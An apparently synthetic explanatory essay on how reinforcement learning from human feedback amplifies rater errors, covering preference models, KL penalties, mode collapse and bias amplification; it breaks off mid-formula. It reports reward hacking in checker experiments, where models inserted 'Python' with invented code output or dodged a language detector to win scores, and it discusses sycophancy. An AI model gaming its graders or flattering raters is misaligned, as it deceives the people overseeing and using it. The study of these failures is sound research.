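# Why optimizing for approval amplifies rater errors

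## How approval becomes a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgments of its outputs. People compare the model's answers and say which they prefer. A second model learns to predict those preferences, and developers then adjust the first model so that its answers score higher with the second. OpenAI used RLHF to build ChatGPT, and *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes it as the main way of finetuning language models before release. It is now one of several stages of training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on the subject, divides the training that follows a model's initial training on internet text into imitation of example answers, tuning on preferences, and reinforcement learning on problems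 whose answers a program can check. RLHF is the dominant method for tuning on preferences.

Raters make mistakes, and training carries some of those mistakes into the model. The easiest way to see how this happens is to follow a single prompt.

### One prompt, two answers

If a user asks why the moon looks so much bigger near the horizon, a language model has many possible replies. For each prompt, it defines a probability distribution over possible outputs, which researchers call a *policy*. The *base policy* is the distribution before any optimization for approval, though developers have usually already trained the model to answer questions as an assistant would.

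The base policy might produce two answers. Answer A says, in four well-written sentences, that light from a low moon passes through more air than light from a high one, so the atmosphere works like a magnifying glass. Answer B says that the moon is no bigger near the horizon, that the effect is an illusion, and that a photograph will show this. Answer B is correct. Answer A reads better and is right that the light passes through more air, but its explanation is wrong.

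A *rater* now sees both and picks one. A rater is anyone who judges the model's outputs during training, such as a hired annotator, a user pressing a thumbs-up button, or another overseer. *Approval* is a favorable judgment from a rater. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the training of InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that set the pattern for ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to rank between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of K answers contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so a contractor produced between 6 and 36 comparisons from one reading of a prompt. In the earlier experiments in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), labelers only picked the best of four answers.

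Say that the rater of the moon answers picks A.

### From choices to scores

Training consumes far more judgments than people can supply, so developers fit a *reward model*, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. It is typically a language model with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a score. To get from choices to numbers, most developers assume the Bradley–Terry model of preference, in which each answer has a score $r$ and the probability that a rater prefers A to B is

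$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}.$$

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the score difference. Only the difference matters, since adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. Turned around, the formula gives the gap that belongs to any given split among raters:

$$r_A - r_B = \ln\frac{P(A \succ B)}{1-P(A \succ B)}.$$

If raters prefer A 60 percent of the time, the gap is ln(0.6/0.4) = ln(1.5), or about 0.405. An even split gives a gap of zero, and a 90/10 split gives about 2.2.

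Developers fit the reward model by adjusting its parameters to reduce its average loss, a penalty for predicting raters' choices badly. The loss for each comparison is $-\ln\sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. If 60 of every 100 raters choose A, the average loss at a gap $d$ is $-0.6\ln\sigma(d) - 0.4\ln\sigma(-d)$. Its slope is $\sigma(d) - 0.6$, so the loss is lowest where $\sigma(d) = 0.6$, which is again a gap of 0.405. The fitted gap depends only on the share of raters who chose each answer, so 60 raters who are fooled by the magnifying-glass story produce the same gap as 60 who correctly spot a better answer.

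Real datasets rarely have a hundred votes on one pair, so the reward model has to estimate scores from features that recur across many thousands of pairs. It then uses those features to score answers to prompts that no rater saw. Even if the moon question isn't in the data, answer A may well score above answer B if raters have tended to favor detailed, confident explanations of other things.

### From scores to a changed policy

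With the reward model in place, the developers return to the policy. They want it to produce answers with high scores without drifting too far from where it began. Writing $\pi$ for the policy, $\pi_0$ for the base policy, $x$ for the prompt and $y$ for an answer, the usual objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\ \ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right].$$

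Training maximizes the expected score minus a penalty for *KL divergence* from the base policy, averaged over prompts. KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is zero when the two agree, and it is measured in nats when calculated with natural logarithms. An answer that the new policy gives three times as often as the base policy contributes ln(3), about 1.1 nats, each time it comes up.

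$\beta$ sets the *optimization pressure*. A larger $\beta$ weakens the penalty and pushes the policy harder toward high scores. Much of the literature, including Lambert's book and the OpenAI papers, instead writes the penalty as $\beta$ times the divergence, so a larger $\beta$ there strengthens the penalty.

To pursue this objective, the developers generate answers with the model, score them, and adjust the model's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more probable, then repeat the cycle. Ouyang and colleagues did this over about 31,000 prompts with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) explains that the penalty discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output and keeps outputs close to the kind the reward model was trained on. Casper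 and colleagues report that without the penalty, models trained this way often end up producing nonsense that scores well. Some newer methods don't use a separate reward model. Direct preference optimization, for instance, adjusts the policy directly from the pairs, but Lambert presents it as a simpler way to solve the same optimization problem.

Another method, *best-of-n*, applies pressure without changing the model. It draws n outputs from the base policy, scores each with the reward model and keeps the one with the highest score. With n = 16, a user who asks about the moon sees the highest-scoring of sixteen answers. The resulting distribution of answers lies at most ln(n) − (n−1)/n nats from the base policy, or about 1.84 nats for n = 16. Best-of-n is useful in experiments because a single whole number controls the pressure.

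### What training on demonstrations does instead

Developers can also train a model on answers that people write, called demonstrations. Ouyang and colleagues first trained GPT-3 on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts, then on rankings. Training on demonstrations aims to make the model's answers match the demonstrators' answers. If three in ten demonstrators say the moon looks big because the atmosphere magnifies it, a model that fits the data perfectly will give that explanation about three times in ten.

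Stiennon and colleagues criticized training on demonstrations because it teaches a model to put probability on every demonstration, including the poor ones, and treats an invented fact no differently from an odd choice of synonym. They trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters on approval instead, and raters preferred its summaries to ones written by people 61 percent of the time. For a model ten times larger, trained only on demonstrations, the figure was 43 percent. Approval training can also remove errors that raters notice. Ouyang and colleagues found that on tasks where the prompt contained all the necessary information, InstructGPT made up information in 21 percent of its answers, against 41 percent for GPT-3. Labelers identified these inventions, so the count leaves out any they missed, but on such tasks they could at least check the answers against the text.

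Casper and colleagues observe that reinforcement learning rewards a policy for giving high-scoring outputs with high probability, regardless of how often those outputs appear in the data. If 60 percent of raters prefer an answer, the objective doesn't require the model to give it 60 percent of the time, so a mistake can become more common in the model's outputs than it was among the raters.

Imitation can also become maximization. In *Against mimicry*, Christiano considers a system that cannot reproduce human behavior exactly, so the result depends on how it approximates that behavior. He writes that the obvious fix is to maximize something, such as a rater's score for how well each action reproduces the intended behavior. He called this sensible, and the only response then well understood, but was looking for ways to avoid the problems that maximization brings.

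### Approval as a target

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and a co-author of both OpenAI papers, had by then proposed an agent designed to seek approval itself. This *approval-directed agent* estimates how highly its human overseer would rate each available action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. *Abstract approval-direction* compares this design with a goal-directed one, in which engineers write down a utility function and build an agent to maximize it.

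Christiano favored the design partly because he thought it would fail less dangerously than an agent with a slightly wrong goal, which might end up working against its users. If the overseer grew apathetic and rated carelessly, he expected the agent merely to do lackluster work and someone to notice. He accepted that the design might limit performance, since an approval-directed chess player makes the moves its overseer believes are good, even if stronger moves are available. He also saw that failing to understand an action might lead an overseer to rate it highly, and that an agent maximizing approval might find and take such actions.

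RLHF is a working method related to this idea. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues used people's choices between clips of play to train agents on Atari games, and Lambert treats that paper as the main reference for the modern method. But RLHF leaves out an important part of the proposal, which referred to the rating an overseer would give on reflection. A training pipeline instead collects the rating a contractor gives while more prompts are waiting.

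### Rater error

Those two ratings differ when the rater makes a *rater error*, a judgment that the rater would withdraw if better informed. The rater who chose the magnifying atmosphere over the plain correct answer made one if seeing two photographs of the moon would change the choice. This case, a fluent wrong answer preferred to a plain correct one, will serve as the example throughout. Raters also disagree for reasons other than error. Casper and colleagues cite three projects in which annotators agreed with one another, or with the researchers, between 63 and 77 percent of the time, and some of the disagreement is surely a matter of taste. A rater who knows that answer A is false but still prefers it for its prose has made no error in this sense.

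Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, tested something close to the moon case. They had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in twelve ways, varying the length, the language mistakes and the factual mistakes, and asked 377 crowd workers to choose between pairs. The factual mistakes were obvious, and one answer recommended ten cups of coffee a day against stress. They computed Elo ratings from the choices, which is the Bradley–Terry model on a different scale. Answers of about 100 words with around three major factual errors were rated 1025, while correct answers of about 50 words were rated 970. This gap implies that crowd workers would favor the long wrong answer about 58 percent of the time, counting a tie as half, which corresponds to a Bradley–Terry gap of about 0.32.

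Twenty annotators with at least a master's degree reversed the order, rating the short correct answers at 1029 and the long wrong ones at 892, though they judged only 200 pairs across all twelve kinds. The crowd also gave some weight to truth, rating long correct answers at 1091, above the long wrong ones, but length seems to have made up for the errors. Evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) similarly took dense answers with many references to be good whether or not the references were credible, and they sometimes missed errors because an answer was fluent and seemed complete.

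Extra time does not always help raters catch errors. Casper and colleagues cite work by Saunders and colleagues in which people with no time limit missed more than half of the critical errors in model-written summaries.

### Whose mistake is it?

A bad answer can also score high because of an error in the reward model. Suppose every rater prefers the correct account of the moon, but in the rest of the data the confident answers were mostly the correct ones. The reward model may then learn to reward confidence and score answer A highest, mispredicting raters who judged well. Casper and colleagues list this problem separately from faults in human feedback, and note that reward models can generalize badly even from correctly labeled data. The two kinds of error can also cancel, when raters favor the wrong answer and the reward model fails to learn that preference.

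Accuracy figures for reward models measure only how well the models predict labelers' choices. Ouyang and colleagues split their labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time, and tested them on the group left out. The models predicted the choices of unfamiliar labelers 69.6 percent of the time, compared with 72.4 percent for labelers in their training data. The labelers agreed with one another 72.6 percent of the time, so there was little room to do better. These figures don't measure how often the labelers were right, and a reward model that predicted their choices perfectly would pass on every error they share.

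Asking new raters can help distinguish the reward model's errors from those of the original raters. If the new raters reject an answer that the reward model favored, the reward model was at fault. If they like it too, either the answer is good or they are making the same mistake as the original raters, and more approval data of the same kind cannot settle which. Developers commonly judge a finished model by asking raters whether they prefer its answers, and Casper and colleagues warn that failures of training and evaluation will then be correlated. A model that has learned the raters' mistake about the atmosphere magnifying things would pass such a test, and might even score higher because of it.

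## What it means to amplify an error instead of copying it

To claim that training on approval has made an error worse, we need a baseline for the model's error rate. The natural baseline is how often the model would make the error if it only copied the raters. But a model can copy what raters write or what they prefer, and the two can give different baselines.

### Copying answers and copying preferences

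A model can copy an error by imitating the raters' own answers. In the example of training on demonstrations, the model blamed the atmosphere 30 percent of the time because three in ten people did. Language models already copy in roughly this way before anyone collects approval, because their initial training rewards them for predicting human text. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) points out that they also pick up the falsehoods and biases in that text.

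The other way is to match the raters' preferences. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, define a *preference-matching* policy as one that gives each answer with probability

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y)}}{\sum_{y'}e^{r(x,y')}},$$

where the sum runs over all possible answers to the prompt. With only two answers this is the Bradley–Terry formula again, so the policy gives an answer exactly as often as raters prefer it. A score gap of 0.405 means that answer A, the magnifying-glass story, comes up 60 percent of the time. With more answers, the share depends on the competition. If there are three different correct explanations, each scoring 0.405 below A, then A's share is 1.5/(1.5 + 3), or one third, even though A would beat any one of them 60 percent of the time.

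A model *copies* an error if it makes the error as often as the raters' own answers or preferences would produce it, and *amplifies* the error if it makes it more often than that. In the moon example, a model that imitated the raters' answers would tell the magnifying-glass story 30 percent of the time, while one that matched their preferences would tell it 60 percent of the time, because some raters who would never write the story still believe it when they read it. A model that tells the story in 45 percent of its answers therefore amplifies the error relative to what raters write, but not relative to what they prefer. When we say that a model amplifies an error, we need to specify which baseline we are using. For approval training, preference matching is usually the fairer baseline, because approval data record only preferences.

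Neither kind of copying makes a good model. A preference-matching policy gives wrong answers about the moon more often than right ones, and Xiao and colleagues call for preference matching only on prompts with no single correct answer. On factual questions, copying is only a baseline for measuring how much a model amplifies errors.

"Amplification" also has a looser meaning. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) studies how often models endorse a user's false belief, and uses the term whenever training raises that rate above the base policy's. If the base policy gives answer A 20 percent of the time and the trained model gives it 50 percent of the time, this would count as amplification, even though a policy that matched the raters' preferences would give A more often still. A model that falls from 90 percent to 80 would not count, even though it still makes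 the error more often than copying the raters' preferences would.

### From 60 percent to always

The plainest case has two answers, of which raters prefer the wrong one 60 percent of the time, and a policy that maximizes expected score with no penalty for leaving the base policy. If the policy gives A with probability $p$, its expected score is

$$p\,r_A+(1-p)\,r_B \;=\; r_B+p\,(r_A-r_B)\;=\;r_B+0.405\,p.$$

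The expected score rises linearly with $p$, the probability of giving the wrong answer. It is 0.243 above $r_B$ at $p = 0.6$, the value for a preference-matching policy, and 0.405 above $r_B$ at $p = 1$. Any probability left on the correct answer lowers the expected score, so the highest-scoring policy gives the wrong answer every time.

The size of the gap between the scores doesn't affect this. Xiao and colleagues use a split of 51 to 49, where the gap is only 0.04, and the policy that maximizes expected score still gives only the majority's answer. They prove that, in general, such a policy gives only answers with the highest score. They call this almost trivial, since a weighted average is highest when all the weight is on the highest value. If two raters in a hundred changed their minds and the split became 49 to 51, the maximizing policy would never give the answer it had always given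 before. The size of the gap still reflects how the raters were divided, but the policy depends only on which score is higher.

Korbak calls this effect *distribution collapse* and notes that it would occur even if training sampled every possible output evenly and the scores captured human preferences perfectly. He worries about the loss of variety, since nobody wants a language model that can write only one text, however good. Variety matters less on a factual question, and collapse would be ideal if the correct answer scored higher. In the moon case, collapse is harmful because a rater error made the wrong answer score higher.

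In practice developers add the KL penalty, which keeps the policy short of 100 percent by an amount that depends on the optimization pressure.

### Mistaken judgments and flawed outputs

The 60 percent is the share of comparisons in which raters choose the wrong explanation. The 100 percent is the share of outputs that contain it, so every user who asks about the moon gets the wrong explanation.

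The share of mistaken judgments can be much smaller than 60 percent. Suppose that in 5 of every 100 comparisons, one of the answers cites an invented study. Raters prefer that answer in 3 of the 5 and judge the other 95 comparisons correctly, so only 3 percent of their judgments are mistaken. But a reward model fitted to these data may add 0.405 to the score of any answer that cites an invented study, and a language model can add such a citation to almost any answer. A policy that maximizes the score will then cite an invented study in every output.

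Only part of the jump from 3 percent to 100 is amplification. A preference-matching policy that chose between each answer with the invented study and the same answer without it would include the study 60 percent of the time. The rise from 3 percent to 60 occurs because the policy can make this mistake on every prompt, while the raters rarely had the chance to. Maximization accounts for the rise from 60 percent to 100.

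### Collapse onto few answers

Xiao and colleagues call it *preference collapse* when a trained model almost entirely disregards a minority's preferences. They trace it to the base policy. When the KL penalty has a weight of one, the odds of A against B after training are the base policy's odds multiplied by the raters' odds. If the base policy favors A by 9 to 1 and raters favor it by 1.5 to 1, the trained policy favors it by 13.5 to 1 and gives A 93 percent of the time. The trained policy can favor the wrong answer even when raters prefer the correct one. If B is correct and raters favor it by 1.5 to 1, but the base policy favors A by 99 to 1, the trained policy still gives A about 98.5 percent of the time.

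Xiao and colleagues tested this in practice by drawing pairs of answers from two language models. The base models usually gave one answer in a pair nearly all of the probability, while the reward model's preferences were more even. After standard RLHF, one of the models, Llama-2-7B, had preferences that differed from the reward model's by 2.23 nats on average. Maximization can't explain a gap that large, because a model that always gave the higher-scoring answer of each pair would differ by at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The trained model's KL divergence from its base was only 0.01 on their measure, so it had probably inherited most of the lopsidedness.

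Xiao and colleagues suspect that length is part of the cause. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its pieces, so a long answer usually has a far lower probability than a short one. This limits what we can learn about errors from the experiment. One wording of the magnifying-glass story may be thousands of times as probable as another, while the story across all its wordings is only moderately common.

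A result from 2026 concerns maximization itself. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, follow the probabilities of different outcomes during idealized training on expected score alone. For any two outcomes $i$ and $j$ they show that

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{p_i}{p_j}=p_i\,a_i-p_j\,a_j,$$

where $a_i$ is the score of outcome $i$ minus the policy's current average score. For the two moon answers, the right-hand side works out to $2p(1-p) \times 0.405$. This is positive whenever the policy gives both answers at all, so the odds of the wrong answer keep growing from any starting point. Growth is fastest when the two are equally common and slows as one takes over.

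The formula also multiplies each outcome's advantage over the average by its current probability, so common outcomes receive larger updates. Imagine a base policy that gives the magnifying-glass story 50 percent of the time, the correct explanation 30 percent of the time, and a useless reply the other 20 percent. Raters like the two explanations equally and score the useless reply one point lower. Both explanations are then 0.2 above the average, but the log-odds of the story over the correct explanation grow at a rate of (0.5 − 0.3) × 0.2 = 0.04, even though raters, on the whole, don't prefer the story. Sinha and colleagues say that collapse occurs even among equally good outcomes, but their formula predicts this only if some other outcome is worse. If every outcome scores the same, all the advantages are zero and the probabilities stay the same, at least until sampling noise changes them.

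In one experiment, a policy moves across a grid towards one of two endpoints that earn the same reward. Thirty-five paths lead to one endpoint and seven to the other. A policy trained with GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, reached both endpoints early in training but soon went to the one with more paths almost every time.

Sinha and colleagues also trained language models on puzzles that have many valid solutions. After ordinary GRPO, the models' answers covered between about 10 and 32 percent of the valid solutions, depending on the kind of puzzle. When the researchers changed the objective to cancel the multiplication by probability, coverage rose to between 44 and 90 percent. Both versions included a KL penalty, which they accept can soften the collapse. These tasks don't depend on human approval, so rater error cannot have caused the low coverage. In approval training,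 the same process would act on any errors in the base policy and the scores.

### The same effect in image classifiers

Machine learning systems exaggerated patterns in their training data well before developers trained them on approval. In *Men Also Like Shopping*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017) studied models that label what is happening in a photograph and who is doing it. The cook was a man in 33 percent of the training photographs of cooking, but in only 16 percent of the trained model's predictions of cooking in new photographs. They called this *bias amplification* and measured it against the proportions in the training data, which amounts to comparing the model with a policy that imitates its labelers.

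Across 212 activities, the model's predictions increased the share of the gender that was already more common by an average of 5.0 percentage points. For activities in which one gender made up more than 70 percent of the people in the training data, the increase was 7.2 points. For example, men were 88 percent of the people tuning something in the training data, and the model predicted a man every time. Only 46 percent of activities showed any amplification. On a separate task with 66 kinds of object, the average increase was 3.6 points, and about two thirds of the objects showed amplification.

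Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, explain the effect with photographs of female healthcare workers, two thirds of them nurses and one third doctors, with nothing in the pictures to tell them apart. A classifier that labels everyone a nurse is right 67 percent of the time, while one that copies the proportions by labeling a random two thirds of the pictures "nurse" and the rest "doctor" is right only $(2/3)^2 + (1/3)^2$, or 56 percent, of the time. The classifier therefore maximizes accuracy by never predicting "doctor", just as the policy maximizes expected score by never giving the less popular answer.

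Taori and Hashimoto also studied what happens when a model's labels enter its successors' training data. They took image categories in which about 70 percent of the people were women. The first model they trained predicted a woman 90 percent of the time. They then retrained the model over 16 rounds on a growing dataset, using the current model to label some of the new images in each round. The rate rose to 95 percent when the model supplied half of the new labels and to 97 percent when it supplied 80 percent. The feedback increased the exaggeration, but most of it was already present after the initial training.

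A similar loop with an image classifier produced almost no amplification. Half the pictures in the dataset showed dogs, and the share of dogs in the classifier's predictions grew by less than one percentage point over 90 rounds. The paper attributes this to the classifier behaving like a sampler, in that its predictions reproduce the proportions in the data even though it always outputs the label with the highest predicted probability.

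How much GPT-2, a small language model, amplified a flaw depended heavily on how it produced text. Taori and Hashimoto counted quotation marks because repetitive outputs tended to be full of them. When the model sampled its text, the average number per output rose from 0.4 to 0.6 over 13 rounds. With beam search, which looks for the most probable text, it rose from 2.5 to 5.7. Favoring the most probable text can also make a flaw rarer. About 23 percent of the original texts were toxic, compared with 14.5 percent of the first beam-search model's outputs and 11.5 percent of the last one's.

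Unlike in the moon case, the training labels in these studies were correct. Women did most of the cooking in the photographs, and errors appeared only in the predictions, when a model labeled a male cook a woman. In approval training, the skew in the data is the raters' preference for a wrong answer, so the data already contain the error.

### Two hard cases

The definition of amplification has to apply prompt by prompt, because a rater's average error rate doesn't determine whether training will amplify the errors. If a rater always prefers the wrong answer on one prompt in a hundred, a policy that matches the rater's preferences always gives the wrong answer on that prompt, and so does a policy that maximizes expected score. Both get 1 percent of outputs wrong, so training has amplified nothing. If the rater prefers the wrong answer on that prompt only 60 percent of the time, matching makes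 0.6 percent of outputs wrong, while maximizing makes 1 percent wrong. If the rater instead has a 1 percent chance of making a careless error on every prompt, matching reproduces the errors at 1 percent, while maximizing removes them. The rater's average error rate is about 1 percent in all three cases.

The share of wrong outputs also depends on the mix of prompts. If users send the prompt the rater misjudges ten times as often as it appeared in training, the share rises from 1 percent to 10 percent, but this isn't amplification, because a policy that copied the rater would show the same rise. If the reward model also learned to favor the flaw on the other 99 prompts, any errors there would count as amplification, because the rater judges those prompts correctly and copying would produce no errors on them. Those errors would come partly from the reward model.

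Training can neither amplify nor correct an error that the base policy already makes on every attempt. If every answer it gives about the moon is the magnifying-glass story, raters never see a correct answer to prefer, and best-of-n can only choose among copies of the same mistake. Shapira and colleagues' formula for the change from training contains the factor $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of the base policy's outputs that contain the error. At $p = 1$ the factor is zero, so training changes nothing. The factor is also zero at $p = 0$, so training cannot introduce an error that the base policy never makes.

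Raters who would prefer the story to a correct answer only 60 percent of the time now get it 100 percent of the time. This is amplification under the definition, because the model makes the error more often than it would by copying the raters, but approval training did not cause it. Comparing a model with its raters shows whether an error is more common than their judgments would make it. Finding out whether approval training caused the increase requires comparing the model with the base policy.

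## Which errors grow and which wash out

Suppose two groups of raters choose the magnifying-glass story equally often, one because people sometimes click the wrong button and the other because they believe the story. Although the two groups have the same error rate, training tends to remove the first group's mistakes and can amplify the second's.

A wrong click is a *random error*, because it has nothing to do with what the answers contain. A *shared error* depends on some feature of the prompt or the answer and recurs across raters. The policy can trigger some shared errors by producing the feature that causes them. For example, if confident detail misleads raters, the policy can add it to almost any answer. Other shared errors stay the same whatever the policy answers, as when raters find astronomy dull and mark down every answer about it by the same amount.

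### What each kind of error does to training

Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, prove that random errors in the scores don't change the average direction of training, provided that they average to zero. The errors make each update noisier, but the extra noise shrinks as the policy generates more outputs per update. Systematic errors behave differently. If every answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ receives its correct score plus an error $b(x,y)$, the average update is

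$$g+\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[b(x,y)\big],$$

where $g$ is the update that correct scores would produce and $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters. Timor and colleagues prove this for REINFORCE, a simple reinforcement learning algorithm, and for policies that take many steps. The formula above is the case of a single answer. More samples do nothing to shrink its second term.

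That term depends on whether the policy can change the average rater error on its answers. If raters score every answer about astronomy too low by the same amount, the policy can't change the average error, and the term is zero. If raters add 0.4 to the score of any answer with confident detail, the average error is 0.4 times the share of answers with confident detail, so the term pushes that share up.

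### Averaging over raters

If nine raters judge independently and each is right 60 percent of the time, the majority is right about 73 percent of the time. With 99 raters, the majority is right about 98 percent of the time. But if all nine share the same misconceptions and are always right or wrong together, the majority is still right only 60 percent of the time. Voting can also make errors more common. In the moon example, each rater has a 60 percent chance of preferring the wrong answer, so a majority of nine independent raters prefers it about 73 percent of the time.

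Real panels often fall in between. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of errors in automatic checkers, the programs and AI models that score answers in place of people. In one study, nine leading AI models serving as judges together provided only about as much information as two independent votes.

Random slips in comparisons weaken a preference but don't reverse it. Suppose raters prefer a correct answer 90 percent of the time, but record the opposite of their choice one time in five. The correct answer then wins 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 74 percent, of the recorded comparisons. The gap in Bradley–Terry scores falls from 2.20 to 1.05, but the correct answer still scores higher, so a policy that maximizes the score still gives it every time. The same slips would reduce the 60 percent preference for the magnifying-glass story to 56 percent, which leaves the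 wrong answer ahead.

With a KL penalty, halving every gap has the same effect as halving the optimization pressure, so the policy stays closer to the base policy. Longer training may not make up the difference.

For a checker that marks answers right or wrong, Gupta and Joshi describe the loss of signal with a single number. If the checker randomly accepts a share $\rho^+$ of wrong answers and rejects a share $\rho^-$ of correct ones, the average scores of correct and wrong answers differ by

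$$J=1-\rho^+-\rho^-.$$

A checker that accepts 20 percent of wrong answers and rejects 30 percent of correct ones has a $J$ of 0.5, so its signal is half as strong as a perfect checker's but points the same way. The signal reverses only when $J$ is negative.

Models can tolerate a surprising amount of this noise. In one study in the survey, Qwen2.5-7B improved from 5 to 72 percent on a set of mathematics problems even though the researchers reversed the scores on 40 percent of the training questions, compared with 76 percent when all the scores were correct. It learned nothing when they reversed half the scores, as the formula predicts. But a Llama model collapsed with 30 percent of scores reversed, where the formula predicts only slower learning, so random errors aren't always harmless.

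### Outperforming the people who supply the data

When raters prefer a wrong answer 60 percent of the time, a policy that maximizes their approval gives that answer every time. The same maximization can also make the policy better than any of its raters, because it removes their careless errors.

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) showed a similar effect in chess. They trained small language models to predict the next move in games from Lichess, an online chess site, using only games by players below a chosen rating. The training data included moves and results, but not the board or the rules. When the models almost always played the move to which they assigned the highest probability, those trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. The models outperformed the players only when they chose moves this way.

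These models learned by imitation rather than from approval, since nobody scored their moves. But playing the most probable move resembles maximizing approval, because the model then always makes the most common choice. Zhang and colleagues prove that a model that perfectly reproduces the mixture of its experts' choices can't beat the best expert, since its expected result is the average of theirs. Always making the most common choice beats the best expert only if those choices are better, on average, than the best expert's own.

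Choosing the most common move filters out a single expert's random mistakes. If there are 20 legal moves and the expert plays at random half the time, the best move comes up 52.5 percent of the time and every other move 2.5 percent, so a model that always plays the most common move never errs. The method also works for a group of specialists who are each excellent in some positions and play at random in the rest. It fails if most players make the same mistake, because the model will then make it every time.

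The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not outperform them, which Zhang and colleagues link to a lack of diversity in the data. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists averaging away mistakes, which it calls *skill denoising*, as one of three ways a model can surpass its sources. The paper also reports that diverse data helps.

### Why raters make the same mistakes

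The people who rate a model's answers have a lot in common. Many will have heard the same wrong explanations at school, and the moon story sounds plausible to anyone who knows that air bends light. Raters also work from the same instructions. If the guidelines favor thorough answers, every rater has a reason to prefer longer ones. A developer may then keep only the raters who agree with its own staff. This removes careless raters but keeps those who share the staff's misconceptions.

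*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that working conditions have a similar effect. Raters often work through contractors, under shared incentives and monitoring, and some may alternate between ranking answers and reviewing disturbing material. If the strain of this work changes which answers raters reward, it could shift many of their judgments in the same direction.

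If most judgments come from exhausted people, and exhaustion makes them favor one kind of answer, the average shifts toward that answer even when everyone judges alone. Checks on how well raters agree would not reveal the shift. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose this as a hypothesis and give a plan for testing it, but they have not measured the effect. They also note that most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation, with much less from ranking answers.

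*BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) splits each rater's bias toward a feature into the average bias across raters and that rater's deviation from it. A policy can learn the average because it depends only on the prompt and the answer. It can't represent the deviations, since they depend on who is judging and the policy never observes that.

They tested this on pairs of answers, each ending with a signature whose first name suggested a gender and a race. Sixty simulated raters, with biases chosen by the researchers, voted on the pairs. When the answers differed only in the name, those signed with names associated with Black people won about 67 percent of the votes, although a third of the raters leaned the other way. The base policy, a small Qwen model, used such names 52 percent of the time. After direct preference optimization, it used them 99 percent of the time, far above the roughly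 67 percent that a preference-matching policy would produce.

### Planting errors in a checker

The policy could add the signature to any answer. To see what happens with other kinds of error, we need experiments that plant many different ones and measure the results. This is easiest when a program does the rating.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained two language models to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can check such sums exactly. The researchers altered the program so that it made particular mistakes, trained the models on its scores, and measured how often the answers were actually correct. At each of 500 steps, a model attempted 64 problems four times each. Training then made an attempt more likely if it had scored above the average for its problem.

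| What the checker did | Qwen3-1.7B, % correct | OLMo3-7B, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| No training yet | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| Made no mistakes | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepted half of all wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejected half of all correct answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejected correct answers in a common format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepted answers within 10 percent of the correct value | 69.2 | 54.3 |
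| Accepted any answer with a certain polite opening word | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepted any answer with the word "Python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Random errors mostly delayed learning. Qwen ended within about 3 points of its score with an accurate checker, but OLMo lost more than 13 points when the checker rejected half of its correct answers.

Consistent rejections did little damage because the models learned to avoid them. In an extreme version, the checker rejected every correct answer written in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo added repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Both then improved at arithmetic.

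Consistently accepting wrong answers was worse. When near misses counted as correct, almost every attempt received full marks by about step 50. Training depends on score differences between attempts at the same problem, so the models had little left to learn from and accuracy plateaued. Rewarding the polite word also led to a plateau. The models put it at the start of their answers and mostly kept reasoning correctly, but greater accuracy no longer raised their scores.

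"Python" led to collapse because the models inserted the word and also wrote what looked like Python code, followed by an invented output. These answers earned full marks but were almost always wrong, so training made the models worse than when they started.

The initial error rate did not predict these outcomes. In another test, the researchers restricted the near misses that the checker accepted to those on one side of the correct value. The checker made fewer mistakes on the untrained model's answers, but training with it gave worse results, especially for OLMo. Egashira and colleagues suggest that the one-sided error pushed the model to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

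### What makes a mistake confident

These results show why it matters both how much an error adds to the score and how often the policy makes use of it. Take some feature that raters or a checker misjudge. Let $p$ be the share of the policy's outputs that have the feature, $s_F$ the average score of those outputs, and $\bar{s}$ the average score of all its outputs to the same prompt. The pressure toward the feature is then

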